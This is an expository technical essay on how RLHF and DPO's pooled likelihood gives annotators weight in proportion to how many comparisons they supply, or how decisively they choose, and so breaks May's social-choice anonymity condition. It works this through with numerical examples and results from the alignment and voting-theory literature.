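# Equal weighting of annotators who supply unequal numbers of comparisons

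## Background: comparisons, reward models and the anonymity requirement

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to adjust a language model so that its answers suit the people who use it. People read two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. Developers pool large numbers of these choices and train the model to produce more responses like the ones people picked. Each choice is a *comparison*, and anyone who makes one is an *annotator*, whether a paid worker, a study participant or a user giving feedback.

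The method does not require annotators to supply equal numbers of comparisons. In the usual training objective every comparison counts once, so a person who supplies ten times as many as someone else has about ten times the weight. This is harmless when everybody agrees, but when people disagree about what a good answer is, the trained model depends on who held each opinion as well as on how many held it. Statisticians and voting theorists would describe that situation quite differently, and both would use the word "anonymous", but with different meanings.

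### From comparisons to a reward model

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) divides the usual pipeline into three phases. First, developers fine-tune a pretrained language model on examples of good answers. In the second phase, the fine-tuned model generates pairs of responses to many prompts, annotators choose between them, and developers use the choices to fit a *reward model*, a function that gives each response to a prompt a numerical score. In the third, developers use reinforcement learning to train the language model to produce responses that score well.

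Good written answers are expensive to collect, and for qualities such as tone, politeness or harmlessness there is seldom a single correct answer to write down. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) point out in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to compose an ideal one. Their running example comes from PRISM, a public dataset of feedback on several language models. A user asked who the South African president is. One model answered Jacob Zuma. Another named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions change, so the user should check a recent source. The second response won. For training, this comparison becomes a triple: the prompt $x$, the preferred response $y^+$ and the rejected response $y^-$.

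The reward model itself is usually a language model with its last layer removed and a new one in its place that outputs a single number, $r(x,y)$. To learn that number from choices, developers need an assumption about how scores produce choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It makes the probability of preferring response $A$ to response $B$ the logistic function of the difference in reward:

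$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Two responses with equal rewards are each chosen half the time. A response whose reward is higher by 1 is chosen about 73% of the time, and one whose reward is higher by 3 about 95%. Only differences in reward matter, so adding the same constant to every reward leaves these percentages unchanged.

### The pooled likelihood

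Suppose the dataset holds $M$ comparisons, numbered $m = 1, \dots, M$. Developers choose the reward function that makes the observed choices most probable, which means maximizing

$$\ell(r) = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \log \sigma\big(r(x_m, y_m^+) - r(x_m, y_m^-)\big).$$

This is the *pooled likelihood* (strictly, its logarithm). Each term is close to zero when the reward model scores the preferred response well above the rejected one, and strongly negative when it scores it well below. Some papers divide the sum by $M$, or flip its sign and call it a loss. Neither change affects which reward function is best.

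The index $m$ runs over comparisons. There is no index for people. To see where it went, let there be $n$ annotators and let annotator $i$ supply $m_i$ comparisons. Grouping the same terms by person gives

$$\ell(r) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=1}^{m_i} \log \sigma\big(r(x_{ij}, y_{ij}^+) - r(x_{ij}, y_{ij}^-)\big).$$

The two versions have the same value, but the second shows that person $i$ contributes $m_i$ terms and that no factor in front corrects for this. The reward $r$ also has no annotator index, so one function has to account for everyone's choices.

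The two omissions have a common justification. If all annotators share one underlying reward function and differ only by random error, then knowing who made a comparison adds nothing, and counting every comparison once is good statistics. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, describe this as the view that "annotators are interchangeable", with conflicting answers read as noisy observations of a common truth. This view seems about right for a question about the South African presidency, but it is much less convincing for one about how blunt medical advice should be, where two careful annotators may keep disagreeing however many pairs they see. In such cases, Halpern and colleagues argue, fitting a reward model aggregates preferences, and the training objective determines the compromise between them without anyone having chosen it.

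### From reward to policy, with or without a reward model

In this literature a *policy*, $\pi(y \mid x)$, is the language model regarded as a probability distribution over responses to each prompt. The reinforcement-learning phase looks for the policy that solves

$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{x,\, y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big).$$

The first part is the average reward. The second is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the new policy has moved from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, usually the fine-tuned model from the first phase. The penalty is there because the reward model is reliable only for responses resembling those it learned from. The ideal solution has a simple form, in which each response's original probability is multiplied by an exponential of its reward and then rescaled:

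$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big).$$

The exponential can amplify small distortions in the reward. If two responses start out equally likely and differ in reward by 0.1, the better one ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other when $\beta = 0.1$, and about 148 times as likely when $\beta = 0.02$. Halpern and colleagues conclude that aggregation errors that look minor in the reward model can become large in the policy.

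Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, reaches the same objective without a separate reward model. They solved the equation above for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x).$$

The awkward term $Z(x)$, a sum over all possible responses, depends only on the prompt. Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is an objective that developers can maximize directly over the language model's own parameters:

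$$\sum_{m=1}^{M} \log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_m^+ \mid x_m)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_m^+ \mid x_m)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_m^- \mid x_m)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_m^- \mid x_m)}\right).$$

DPO drops the reward model and the reinforcement learning but still pools the comparisons, summing over the same $M$ comparisons, again with no index for people. Rafailov and colleagues describe a weight on each example in the DPO update, which is larger the more wrongly the current model orders the pair. This weight depends on the comparison, so it does not correct for annotators supplying unequal numbers of comparisons. Two annotators who gave the same answer to the same pair would get the same weight whether they had answered one question or a thousand.

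### Voters, profiles and May's anonymity condition

Social choice theory studies procedures that turn individual inputs, such as votes or preferences, into a collective decision. In *Social Choice Theory*, the philosopher Christian List describes the simplest case, in which $n$ individuals choose between two alternatives. Individual $i$ casts a vote $v_i$, equal to $1$ for the first alternative or $-1$ for the second. The list of votes $(v_1, \dots, v_n)$ is a *profile*, and an *aggregation rule* $f$ is a function that assigns a decision to every profile. Majority rule adds up the votes and takes the sign of the total. Weighted majority rule first multiplies each vote $v_i$ by that individual's weight $w_i$.

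May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that majority rule is the only rule for two alternatives that meets four conditions. The rule must give an answer for every possible profile. It must treat the two alternatives alike, so that reversing every vote reverses the decision. It must respond positively to votes, so that a tie breaks in favor of an alternative that gains a supporter. And it must satisfy *anonymity*: for every reordering $\tau$ of the individuals,

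$$f(v_1, \dots, v_n) = f(v_{\tau(1)}, \dots, v_{\tau(n)}).$$

Anonymity means that if two people exchange preferences, the collective result stays the same. Despite its name, the condition has nothing to do with secrecy. Bartholdi, Hann-Caruthers and colleagues (2021), in *Equitable Voting Rules*, quote May's remark that the condition "might well be termed anonymity" but that "a more usual label is equality".

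Hansen (2009), in *Kenneth O. May*, illustrates a failure of the anonymity condition with a majority rule under which individual 1's vote counts twice. Suppose there are three people. If individual 1 favors the first alternative and the other two favor the second, the result is a two-to-two tie. If individuals 1 and 2 then exchange preferences, the second alternative wins by three votes to one, even though one person still supports the first alternative and two still support the second. The outcome changes because it depends on which person holds the minority view.

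List notes that weighted majority rules with unequal weights violate anonymity, though a small inequality may never change the result of a yes-or-no vote. With weights of 1, 1 and 1.5, any two of three people still outvote the third. A reward model is more sensitive to unequal weights because its output is a continuous score, which even a slight change in someone's weight will generally change.

Only the anonymity condition from May's theorem carries over to RLHF. His conclusion about majority rule does not, because the theorem covers only two alternatives. Hansen points out that with three or more, several quite different methods, including plurality voting and voting by rank order, meet natural versions of the same conditions.

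### One person, one vote

The political slogan "one person, one vote" is similar to anonymity but not identical to it. Its legal history in the United States concerns unequal weights. Georgia's county unit system assigned votes in statewide primaries to counties rather than individuals. According to the Supreme Court's 1963 opinion in *Gray v. Sanders*, one unit vote represented 938 residents in Echols County and 92,721 in Fulton County, so one Echols resident had as much influence as 99 Fulton residents. In *Hadley v. Junior College District* (1970), the Court restated the principle as a right to have one's vote "counted with substantially the same weight" as any other voter's.

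The slogan demands that each person cast one ballot and that all ballots weigh the same. May's condition assumes the first demand, since each individual appears in the profile exactly once, and formalizes the second, on which it is stricter than the slogan. Bartholdi and colleagues imagine nine voters in three counties of three, where each county elects a representative by majority and the representatives then decide by majority. Voters 1 to 5 support policy A and voters 6 to 9 support policy B. Policy A carries two counties and wins. If voters 5 and 9 exchange votes, B carries two counties and wins instead. The rule is therefore not anonymous, although Bartholdi and colleagues regard such systems as equitable in a weaker sense because the counties are equal in size and no voter has a privileged role.

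### What an election guarantees and preference data does not

In an ordinary election, it is settled before counting starts that each voter has one ballot and that all voters answer the same question. List includes this in the definition of an aggregation rule, which applies to a fixed set of individuals and a fixed decision. Majority rule among two people is therefore a different mathematical object from majority rule among three.

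Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, compare social choice with RLHF and find that each RLHF annotator sees only a small part of an unlimited space of prompts and responses, with no guarantee about who judges what. One person may have compared forty pairs of poems and another three pairs of tax explanations. Some developers do collect several labels for the same pair and keep the majority's choice, which amounts to a small election on that pair. The voters can still differ from one pair to the next, and a busy annotator may vote on a great many pairs.

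Theoretical work on RLHF often assumes the missing guarantees. In *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (2024), Ge, Halpern and colleagues have each voter rank all the candidate responses, and their loss function counts the voters who prefer one response to another. They acknowledge that real datasets consist of pairwise comparisons and say the simplification is not a fundamental limitation. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) defines the pooled probability that one response beats another as an average over $n$ annotators, each with weight $1/n$. These assumptions are reasonable for studying other questions about aggregation, but a result proved about "pooled preferences" may concern an average over people, whereas the training run it is meant to describe averaged over comparisons.

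*Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) lists how to combine judgments among the choices that pipeline designers face, alongside how to select annotators, and finds that technical reports often explain such choices only partly or not at all. Whether annotators are voters is disputed, but the comparison with voting at least draws attention to the choice of how to combine their judgments.

### Two meanings of "anonymous"

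Machine-learning papers regularly call RLHF anonymous. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, use "anonymous RLHF" for fitting one set of parameters to pooled labels, "ignoring who produced them". *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) describes labelers as "usually anonymous" in the everyday sense that nobody has recorded their identity, and presents its method, which uses response times, as having the advantage of not needing to track individuals. In both papers, "anonymous" means that names are absent from the data or the calculation.

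This usage relies on *label symmetry*, which means that shuffling or deleting the names attached to the comparisons does not change the result. The pooled likelihood has this property because it contains no names.

May's condition is about people. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, state it as the requirement that the output not change if two voters swap ballots before submitting them. They add that it rules out any scheme in which some voters' votes count for more than others'. Label symmetry allows such schemes. Wojtowicz and colleagues observe that anonymous RLHF sets people's weights implicitly, through who enters the labeling pool, which suggests that the procedure is not anonymous in May's sense.

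The two ideas probably came to share a word because they coincide in an election with one ballot each. Shuffling the names on the ballots produces the same pile of ballots as having the voters exchange preferences, so a count that ignores names also treats people equally. The two operations differ once people supply different numbers of comparisons. Shuffling names still leaves every comparison unchanged, but the test for anonymity is to have someone who answered 500 questions and someone who answered 5 exchange opinions, with each still answering as many questions as before, and this changes the comparisons themselves.

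## How the pooled likelihood turns comparisons into votes

Developers usually read a difference in reward as a prediction about a person. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT models, describes the difference as the log-odds that "a human labeler" will prefer one response to the other (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that they will to the probability that they won't). If labelers disagree, the prediction depends on which labeler is meant. Under the pooled likelihood, it is in effect whoever made a comparison drawn at random from the dataset.

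### One prompt and two responses

Take a single prompt with two responses, A and B, and suppose that annotators have compared them $M$ times in all. Only the difference in reward, $d = r(A) - r(B)$, matters. If A won $W$ of the comparisons, the pooled likelihood is

$$\ell(d) = W \log \sigma(d) + (M - W)\log \sigma(-d).$$

Its derivative is $W - M\sigma(d)$, which equals zero when $\sigma(d) = W/M$. Call this fraction $\hat p$, the pooled win share of A. The best-fitting difference in reward is then its log-odds:

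$$\hat d = \log \frac{\hat p}{1 - \hat p}.$$

To see how each person enters, suppose annotator $i$ made $m_i$ of the comparisons and chose A in a fraction $p_i$ of them. A's wins add up to $\sum_i m_i p_i$, so

$$\hat p = \sum_i s_i\, p_i, \qquad s_i = \frac{m_i}{M}.$$

The fraction $s_i$ is annotator $i$'s *labeling share*. The pooled win share is the average of the annotators' own win shares, weighted by labeling share.

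The same thing happens on a larger scale. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (Dumoulin, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) rewrites the training loss as a Kullback–Leibler divergence between the choice probabilities in the data and those of the model. The loss is lowest when the two agree on every pair, so training pushes a reward model toward the choice frequencies in the dataset, which are calculated over comparisons rather than annotators.

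Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model, such as an annotator's identity. They imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid program for low-income students. The trained chatbot mentions the grant less often, which helps most customers slightly and harms the poorer ones a great deal. In their formal version, 80% of users might have high incomes. The company would get the same chatbot if only half of its customers had high incomes but that half supplied 80% of the feedback.

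### Six annotators

Suppose the prompt is a medical question, A is a blunt answer and B is a gentle one. One annotator makes 600 comparisons and prefers A 90% of the time. Five others make 80 comparisons each and prefer A 10% of the time. A wins 540 comparisons from the first annotator and 8 from each of the others, for a total of 580 out of 1,000. The pooled win share is 0.58, so the difference in reward is $\log(0.58/0.42)$, or about 0.32 in favor of A.

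The blunt answer therefore gets the higher reward, although five of the six people prefer the gentle one by nine to one. This happens because the prolific annotator has 60% of the weight and each of the others has 8%. Counting each person once would put A's share at about 0.23.

The result is the same if the 1,000 comparisons cover different medical questions, which is more realistic than asking one person to judge the same pair 600 times. If each question has a blunt and a gentle answer that differ in no other way, the reward model has only the value of bluntness to learn, and it learns this from the same 580 wins and 420 losses.

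### Which symmetry fails

The example shows that label symmetry and anonymity are different properties. The derivation below is original, not a published theorem, and uses only the formula for $\hat p$.

| Change to the data | Wins for A | Pooled share | Reward of A minus reward of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 580 of 1,000 | 0.58 | +0.32 |
| Someone shuffles or deletes the names | 580 of 1,000 | 0.58 | +0.32 |
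| The prolific annotator and one other exchange whole datasets, counts included | 580 of 1,000 | 0.58 | +0.32 |
| The same two exchange preferences but keep their counts | 164 of 1,000 | 0.164 | −1.63 |

In the exchange of whole datasets, the prolific annotator swaps all 600 of their comparisons for the other person's 80, so the full set of comparisons stays the same. The last row is May's test. The prolific annotator now prefers B and gives A 60 wins out of 600, while the other person now prefers A and gives it 72 out of 80. The remaining four still give A 32 wins between them. Before and after the exchange, one person prefers A and five prefer B, yet the reward model reverses its ranking of the two answers.

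In general, if annotators $i$ and $j$ exchange preferences and keep their counts, the pooled share changes by

$$\frac{(m_i - m_j)(p_j - p_i)}{M}.$$

This is zero only if the two people supplied the same number of comparisons or had the same preferences. So on a single pair, the pooled likelihood satisfies anonymity for every set of preferences exactly when all annotators supplied the same number of comparisons.

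A defender of pooling might define a ballot as everything a person submitted. The pooled likelihood is then anonymous, because exchanging two annotators' whole datasets leaves it unchanged. But by that definition, an election in which some residents may vote ten times is also anonymous, provided the tellers ignore names. The number of comparisons a person made mostly reflects how long they worked, not their opinion of the responses.

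Conitzer and colleagues discuss *false-name-proofness*, the property that nobody can gain by taking part several times under different accounts. They consider it relevant to votes held over the internet. In pooled preference data, an annotator who wants more influence does not need a second account, because submitting a hundred extra comparisons from the first works just as well.

### When one person decides a pair

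If annotator $i$ always chooses A and everyone else always chooses B, the pooled share of A is $s_i$. An annotator who supplies more than half of the comparisons on a pair and always chooses the same response therefore decides alone which response gets the higher reward.

Inconsistency raises the threshold slightly. Someone who chooses A with frequency $p_i$ is certain to win only if $s_i p_i > 1/2$, which for a frequency of 90% means a labeling share above 56%. The prolific annotator in the example has 60%, so A would have won even if the other five had chosen B every time (the pooled share would have been 0.54). If the opponents are as inconsistent as the person they oppose, as in the original example, the threshold returns to one half. With 400 comparisons, the prolific annotator would have tied with the other five.

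Depending on how those five people answer, the pooled share could still lie anywhere from 0.54 to 0.94, and the difference in reward anywhere from 0.16 to 2.75. A majority of the comparisons settles which response gets the higher reward, but not by how much. If the other comparisons are evenly split, any share, however small, is enough to settle the order.

This argument uses an annotator's share of the labels on a single pair, and in many datasets one annotator supplies all of them. In the basic procedure that Conitzer and colleagues describe, one evaluator judges the responses to each prompt, so nobody can outvote that evaluator. Opinions mix only because the reward model generalizes from one prompt to similar ones, so analyzing a single pair is not enough to show what happens in practice.

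### More than two responses

With three or more responses to a prompt, one set of rewards usually cannot match every pairwise frequency. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that if the data cover all pairs evenly, the fitted rewards rank the responses by *Borda count*, which here means a response's average probability of beating another. The name comes from a voting rule in which each voter ranks the candidates and each candidate scores a point for every rival ranked below it.

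Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, strengthen this result. Let $\lambda$ be the strength of a small penalty on large rewards, which guarantees that a best fit exists. For every response $x$, the fitted reward satisfies

$$\text{win rate of } x \text{ in the data} = \text{win rate of } x \text{ under the model} + \lambda\, \hat r(x).$$

Apart from the penalty's effect, the model reproduces each response's average win rate. People who supply more comparisons have more influence on those win rates, and therefore on the fitted model.

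Procaccia and colleagues avoid this problem by assuming that an annotator is drawn uniformly at random for each query. They call a dataset *representative* when its choice frequencies equal the average over annotators, with each annotator counted once. The six annotators' data would not be representative, and more data would not help. If the same people supplied a hundred times as many comparisons in the same proportions, the pooled share would converge on 0.58.

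### Many prompts and the random labeler

Wojtowicz and colleagues extend the account to many prompts. They describe each response by a list of numerical features and assume that a person's utility is a weighted sum of those features. A query $z$ consists of a prompt and two candidate responses. Let $\alpha_z$ be the difference between the two lists of features and $\theta_n$ the weights of person $n$. The first response is worth $\alpha_z^\top \theta_n$ more to that person than the second. The trained model has its own weights, $\hat\theta$, and chooses the first response with probability $\sigma(\alpha_z^\top \hat\theta)$. A person's welfare is the average utility they gain from the model's choices compared with choosing by coin flip.

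Write $q(n \mid z)$ for person $n$'s labeling share on query $z$, and let $\mu_z$ be the frequency with which annotators choose the first response when each of them counts in proportion to that share. At the best fit, the derivative of the pooled likelihood is zero, which means that

$$\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\big(\mu_z - \sigma(\alpha_z^\top \hat\theta)\big)\,\alpha_z\Big] = 0.$$

The inner bracket is the model's error on query $z$, the gap between the pooled frequency and the model's probability. The equation requires the errors, multiplied by the features, to average to zero, but the model may still be wrong on every query. Each person's utility is a weighted sum of the same features, so the errors multiplied by any person's utility also average to zero.

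Everyone therefore fares exactly as well as they would if the first response were chosen with probability $\mu_z$. One way to do this is to draw an annotator at random for each query, with probability equal to their labeling share on it, and let that person choose. This equivalence is Wojtowicz and colleagues' Proposition 4.

A corollary covers the case in which annotators never make mistakes and each annotator's labeling share is the same on every query. Pooled RLHF then has the same welfare effects as a *random dictatorship*, a voting procedure that draws one voter by lottery and lets their preferences decide everything. Each annotator's chance of being drawn equals their labeling share. If the six annotators had been perfectly consistent, the prolific one would have been the dictator with probability 0.6 and each of the others with probability 0.08. In practice there is one trained model,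 and the randomness in its choices gives each person the same average welfare as the lottery would.

#### What the theorem assumes

Linear utility is the strongest assumption. Suppose the features capture length and tone but not whether a drug dose is correct. Errors that cancel out on length and tone may still fall mostly on responses with wrong doses, and people who care about doses could then do better or worse than they would under the random labeler. Wojtowicz and colleagues say their results hold exactly if developers keep the model's internal representation fixed and train only a linear layer on top. If training also changes the representation, as it usually does, the theorem is an approximation, and they leave its accuracy to future work. They fitted 2,387 annotators of a public dataset of language-model responses with fifteen features, but do not suggest that fifteen are enough in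 practice.

The queries in training must also have the same distribution as the queries in use, because the errors cancel on average over the training queries. If annotators mostly judged poems and users mostly ask about tax, the errors may not cancel over the tax questions.

Only the corollary depends on noise-free labels. With noisy labels, the model's effect on welfare is still an average over people weighted by labeling share, provided the shares are constant, but each person contributes the effect of their own noisy choices instead of their ideal. The difference from a random dictatorship shrinks exponentially as people answer more decisively. While labels are noisy, an annotator can gain influence by answering more decisively than they feel, so supplying equal numbers of comparisons need not give annotators equal influence.

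The least realistic assumption is probably that each person's labeling share is the same for every query. If one person labels all the medical prompts and none of the poems, that person alone determines the outcome for medicine and has no say in poetry. Proposition 4 allows for this by using a separate labeling share for each query. But then no single lottery over people describes the outcome, and a person's share of the whole dataset may be a poor guide to their influence on any one topic.

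#### Shares as something to choose

Random dictatorships are *strategyproof*, meaning that nobody can get a better result by misstating their preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues add the condition that the odds in the lottery must not depend on what people report. Labeling shares may meet this condition, but they depend on how much people work, so an annotator who gains nothing by lying about which response they prefer can still gain influence by working another shift.

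The same paper also shows how much a developer could influence the trained model by deciding who labels which queries. With suitable labeling shares, pooled training can reproduce any model that, on every query, values the first response's advantage over the second at an amount between the lowest and highest values people give it. This includes every weighted average of the people's preferences. If everyone has an equal share on every query, at most one model fits exactly, ignoring differences that can't be detected from the queries. Wojtowicz and colleagues conclude that anonymous RLHF is "pinned to at most one parameter", but their proof sets every person's share to $1/N$, and pooling comparisons without names does not ensure that.

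### From the reward to the policy, and to DPO

The random-labeler theorem is about a model that chooses between two given responses with the fitted probabilities. A finished language model generates its own responses, and reinforcement learning has usually sharpened its preferences. For the pair A and B, the standard solution with penalty $\beta$ gives

$$\frac{\pi(A)}{\pi(B)} = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} \left(\frac{\hat p}{1 - \hat p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

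Suppose A and B are the only two responses and are equally likely at the start. With $\beta = 1$, the model gives the blunt answer 58% of the time, as the random labeler would. With $\beta = 0.1$, the blunt answer becomes 25 times as likely as the gentle one, so the gentle answer appears only 4% of the time, even though five of the six annotators prefer it.

Without a penalty, the policy always gives the response that the larger side prefers. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) constructs a population of nearly equal groups, each with one favorite response and no preference among the rest. One group is larger than average by a small amount $\varepsilon$, and another is smaller by the same amount. The larger group's favorite beats the smaller group's with probability $1/2 + \varepsilon$, and the resulting policy gives only the larger group's favorite, however small $\varepsilon$ is. The groups in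 this example differ in population, but in pooled data a group could gain the same advantage by labeling slightly more comparisons than the others, even if it had fewer members.

Free generation can also produce results that no individual annotator would choose. Dumoulin and colleagues simulated two annotators who rate coffee at different temperatures. One likes it iced and supplies two fifths of the comparisons on average, while the other likes it hot and supplies the rest. A model trained on the pooled data, with no record of who made each comparison, learned to serve lukewarm coffee, which neither annotator enjoys. Pooling a simulated preference for short sentences with one for long sentences similarly produced a model that wrote many medium-length sentences. A random labeler would have served iced coffee to some customers and hot coffee to others, so the theorem about pairwise choices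 does not necessarily describe what a chatbot will write.

All of this applies to direct preference optimization as well. Rafailov and colleagues prove that, under mild assumptions, every reward function differs from one of DPO's form, $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, only by an amount that depends on the prompt. Switching to DPO therefore excludes no reward function that matters. For a sufficiently flexible model the best fit is the same, and for A and B it satisfies

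$$\beta \log \frac{\pi(A)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(B)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B)} = \log \frac{\hat p}{1 - \hat p}.$$

Rearranging this gives the formula for $\pi(A)/\pi(B)$ above. The pooled share $\hat p$ is the same average weighted by labeling shares, so the prolific annotator's 600 comparisons count as much in DPO as in a reward model.

### How rankings multiply a person's weight

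Some developers ask annotators to rank several responses and then split each ranking into pairs. Ranking $K$ responses yields $K(K-1)/2$ comparisons, so four responses give 6 and nine give 36. An annotator who ranks nine responses reads little more than twice as much as one who ranks four, but supplies six times as many comparisons. Most of the 36 are redundant, since the eight comparisons between neighbors in the ranking determine the other 28.

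If two people each rank responses to a hundred prompts, one with four responses per prompt and the other with nine, the first supplies 600 comparisons and the second 3,600. In a pooled likelihood their labeling shares are 14% and 86%, although both handled the same number of prompts. This matters only if ranking lengths differ from person to person. If developers assign lengths at random and everyone ranks responses to many prompts, the difference largely evens out.

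OpenAI's researchers met this multiplication while training InstructGPT, as *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports. They asked labelers to rank between four and nine responses to each prompt. When they shuffled the resulting comparisons into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, meaning that it fitted the training examples at the expense of new ones. Each response could appear in $K - 1$ separate updates, which had much the same effect as repeating the data. Their remedy was to process all the comparisons from one ranking together and to divide their total by the number of pairs:

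$$\sum_{t} \frac{1}{\binom{K_t}{2}} \sum_{(y^+,\,y^-)\, \in\, \text{ranking } t} \log \sigma\big(r(x_t, y^+) - r(x_t, y^-)\big), \qquad \binom{K_t}{2} = \frac{K_t(K_t - 1)}{2}.$$

Here $t$ indexes the rankings, and $K_t$ is the number of responses in ranking $t$. The change also saved computation, because the reward model had to process each response only once per ranking.

As a side effect, every ranking now has a total weight of one, whether it covers four responses or nine. The two people in the example above would have equal weight. But a person's total weight still equals the number of prompts they ranked, so someone who ranks a thousand prompts has ten times the weight of someone who ranks a hundred, just as they would if each prompt had only two responses.

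OpenAI had hired about 40 contractors for this and related work, and those who produced the training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. Some of the disagreement was surely carelessness or chance, but to the extent that it reflected lasting differences of opinion, the number of prompts each contractor ranked affected the result. The project limited prompts to 200 per user ID, but this cap applied to the customers who wrote the prompts and did not limit how many each contractor ranked.

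## Why equal counts do not guarantee equal influence

The pooled likelihood treats annotators equally on a single pair of responses when each supplies the same number of comparisons of that pair. But a training set contains many prompts, and stopping every annotator at 100 comparisons in total does not give them equal influence on any particular prompt or on the finished model.

### Who judges which prompts

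Suppose six annotators each make 100 comparisons between a blunt answer and a gentle one. The first chooses the blunt answer 90% of the time, and the other five choose it 10% of the time. The developer gives the first annotator all the medical questions and the other five all the requests for feedback on a poem.

The blunt answer wins 90 of the 100 medical comparisons and 50 of the 500 poetry comparisons. A reward model that fits the two topics separately gives bluntness a reward of +2.20 on medical questions and −2.20 on poems. Medical advice therefore comes out blunt, although five of the six annotators prefer it gentle. If each annotator had divided their 100 comparisons between the topics in the same proportions, the blunt answer would have won 23% of the time on both topics, and its reward would have been −1.19 on both.

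This example fails May's test even though the annotators supply equal numbers of comparisons. If the first annotator swaps preferences with one of the others while each keeps their own prompts, the medical reward changes sign.

The result also depends on how the reward model generalizes. A model with a single value for bluntness across all topics would learn a value of −1.19 from 140 wins in 600 comparisons, the same as if the developer had mixed the assignments. A real reward model probably falls somewhere between this and learning a separate value for each topic. The five poetry annotators would then influence how it scores medical advice, to a degree that depends on how similarly the model represents the two kinds of prompt.

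The difference between equal counts and equal influence matters most when each prompt has only one annotator. Dai and Fleisig divide preference modeling into the problems of generalizing people's preferences to new outputs and aggregating them when people disagree, and find that research has concentrated almost entirely on generalization. With one annotator per prompt, the two problems merge because the model combines annotators' opinions only by generalizing across prompts. A model flexible enough to memorize every prompt would not combine them at all.

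Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF*, take one labeler per comparison to be the usual practice, since a second would double the cost of annotation. They prove that if exactly one person judges each pair of responses to a prompt, the fitted rewards rank the *Condorcet winner* (a response that beats every other by majority vote) first whenever one exists. They offer the theorem as an explanation of why RLHF works well in practice, but each majority in it consists of one person, so assigning the pairs to different people might have changed which response won.

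Assigning prompts to annotators at random gives everyone the same expected share of each topic. This works well for large topics but less well for small ones. If a topic has ten prompts with one annotator each, at most ten people judge it, even if the developer employs forty. Random assignment is also hard to arrange when the annotators are users giving feedback on their own conversations, because they choose the topics themselves.

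### Strong and weak preferences

Even if everyone judges the same prompts equally often, the pooled likelihood gives people different weights according to how decisively they choose. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2025), in *The Sign Estimator*, work out these weights for linear utilities. As before, $\theta_i$ stands for person $i$'s weights on the features and $\alpha$ for the difference in features between two responses. If $\alpha$ follows a normal distribution with mean zero and annotators have equal labeling shares, the fitted weights satisfy

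$$\hat\theta \;\propto\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\,\theta_i, \qquad w_i = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\big[\sigma'(\alpha^\top\theta_i)\big], \qquad \sigma'(t) = \sigma(t)\,\big(1-\sigma(t)\big).$$

The proof uses the fact that, at the best fit, the average of $\sigma(\alpha^\top\hat\theta)\,\alpha$ over queries equals the average of $\sigma(\alpha^\top\theta_i)\,\alpha$ over queries and people. For normally distributed $\alpha$ and any weights $\theta$, Stein's lemma turns the average of $\sigma(\alpha^\top\theta)\,\alpha$ over queries into $\theta$ multiplied by the average slope of the logistic curve and by the covariance matrix of $\alpha$, which cancels from both sides.

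The slope $\sigma'$ is greatest, at 0.25, where a person is indifferent, and close to zero where their choice is nearly certain. Someone who feels strongly about most pairs therefore has a low $w_i$. Compared with a simple average of everyone's utilities, pooling gives less weight to people with strong, consistent preferences.

Aouad and colleagues give a case with two people and two independent features, which we can call thoroughness and informality, each with variance 1. The first person has weights $(2, -1)$, so they like thorough answers and dislike informal ones. The second has weights $(0, 1)$, so they like informal answers and don't care about thoroughness. The average of their weights is $(1, 0)$, so their opinions on informality cancel and only thoroughness counts.

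The average slopes are about 0.141 for the first person and 0.207 for the second, which gives them 41% and 59% of the total weight. The fitted weights are proportional to

$$0.141 \times (2,-1) + 0.207 \times (0,1) \approx (0.28,\ 0.07),$$

or about $(1, 0.23)$. The reward model therefore favors informality, although the two people made the same number of comparisons and cared equally about it in opposite directions. If one response is more thorough by 0.1 and less informal by 1, the two people together gain slightly from it, but the reward model gives it the lower score.

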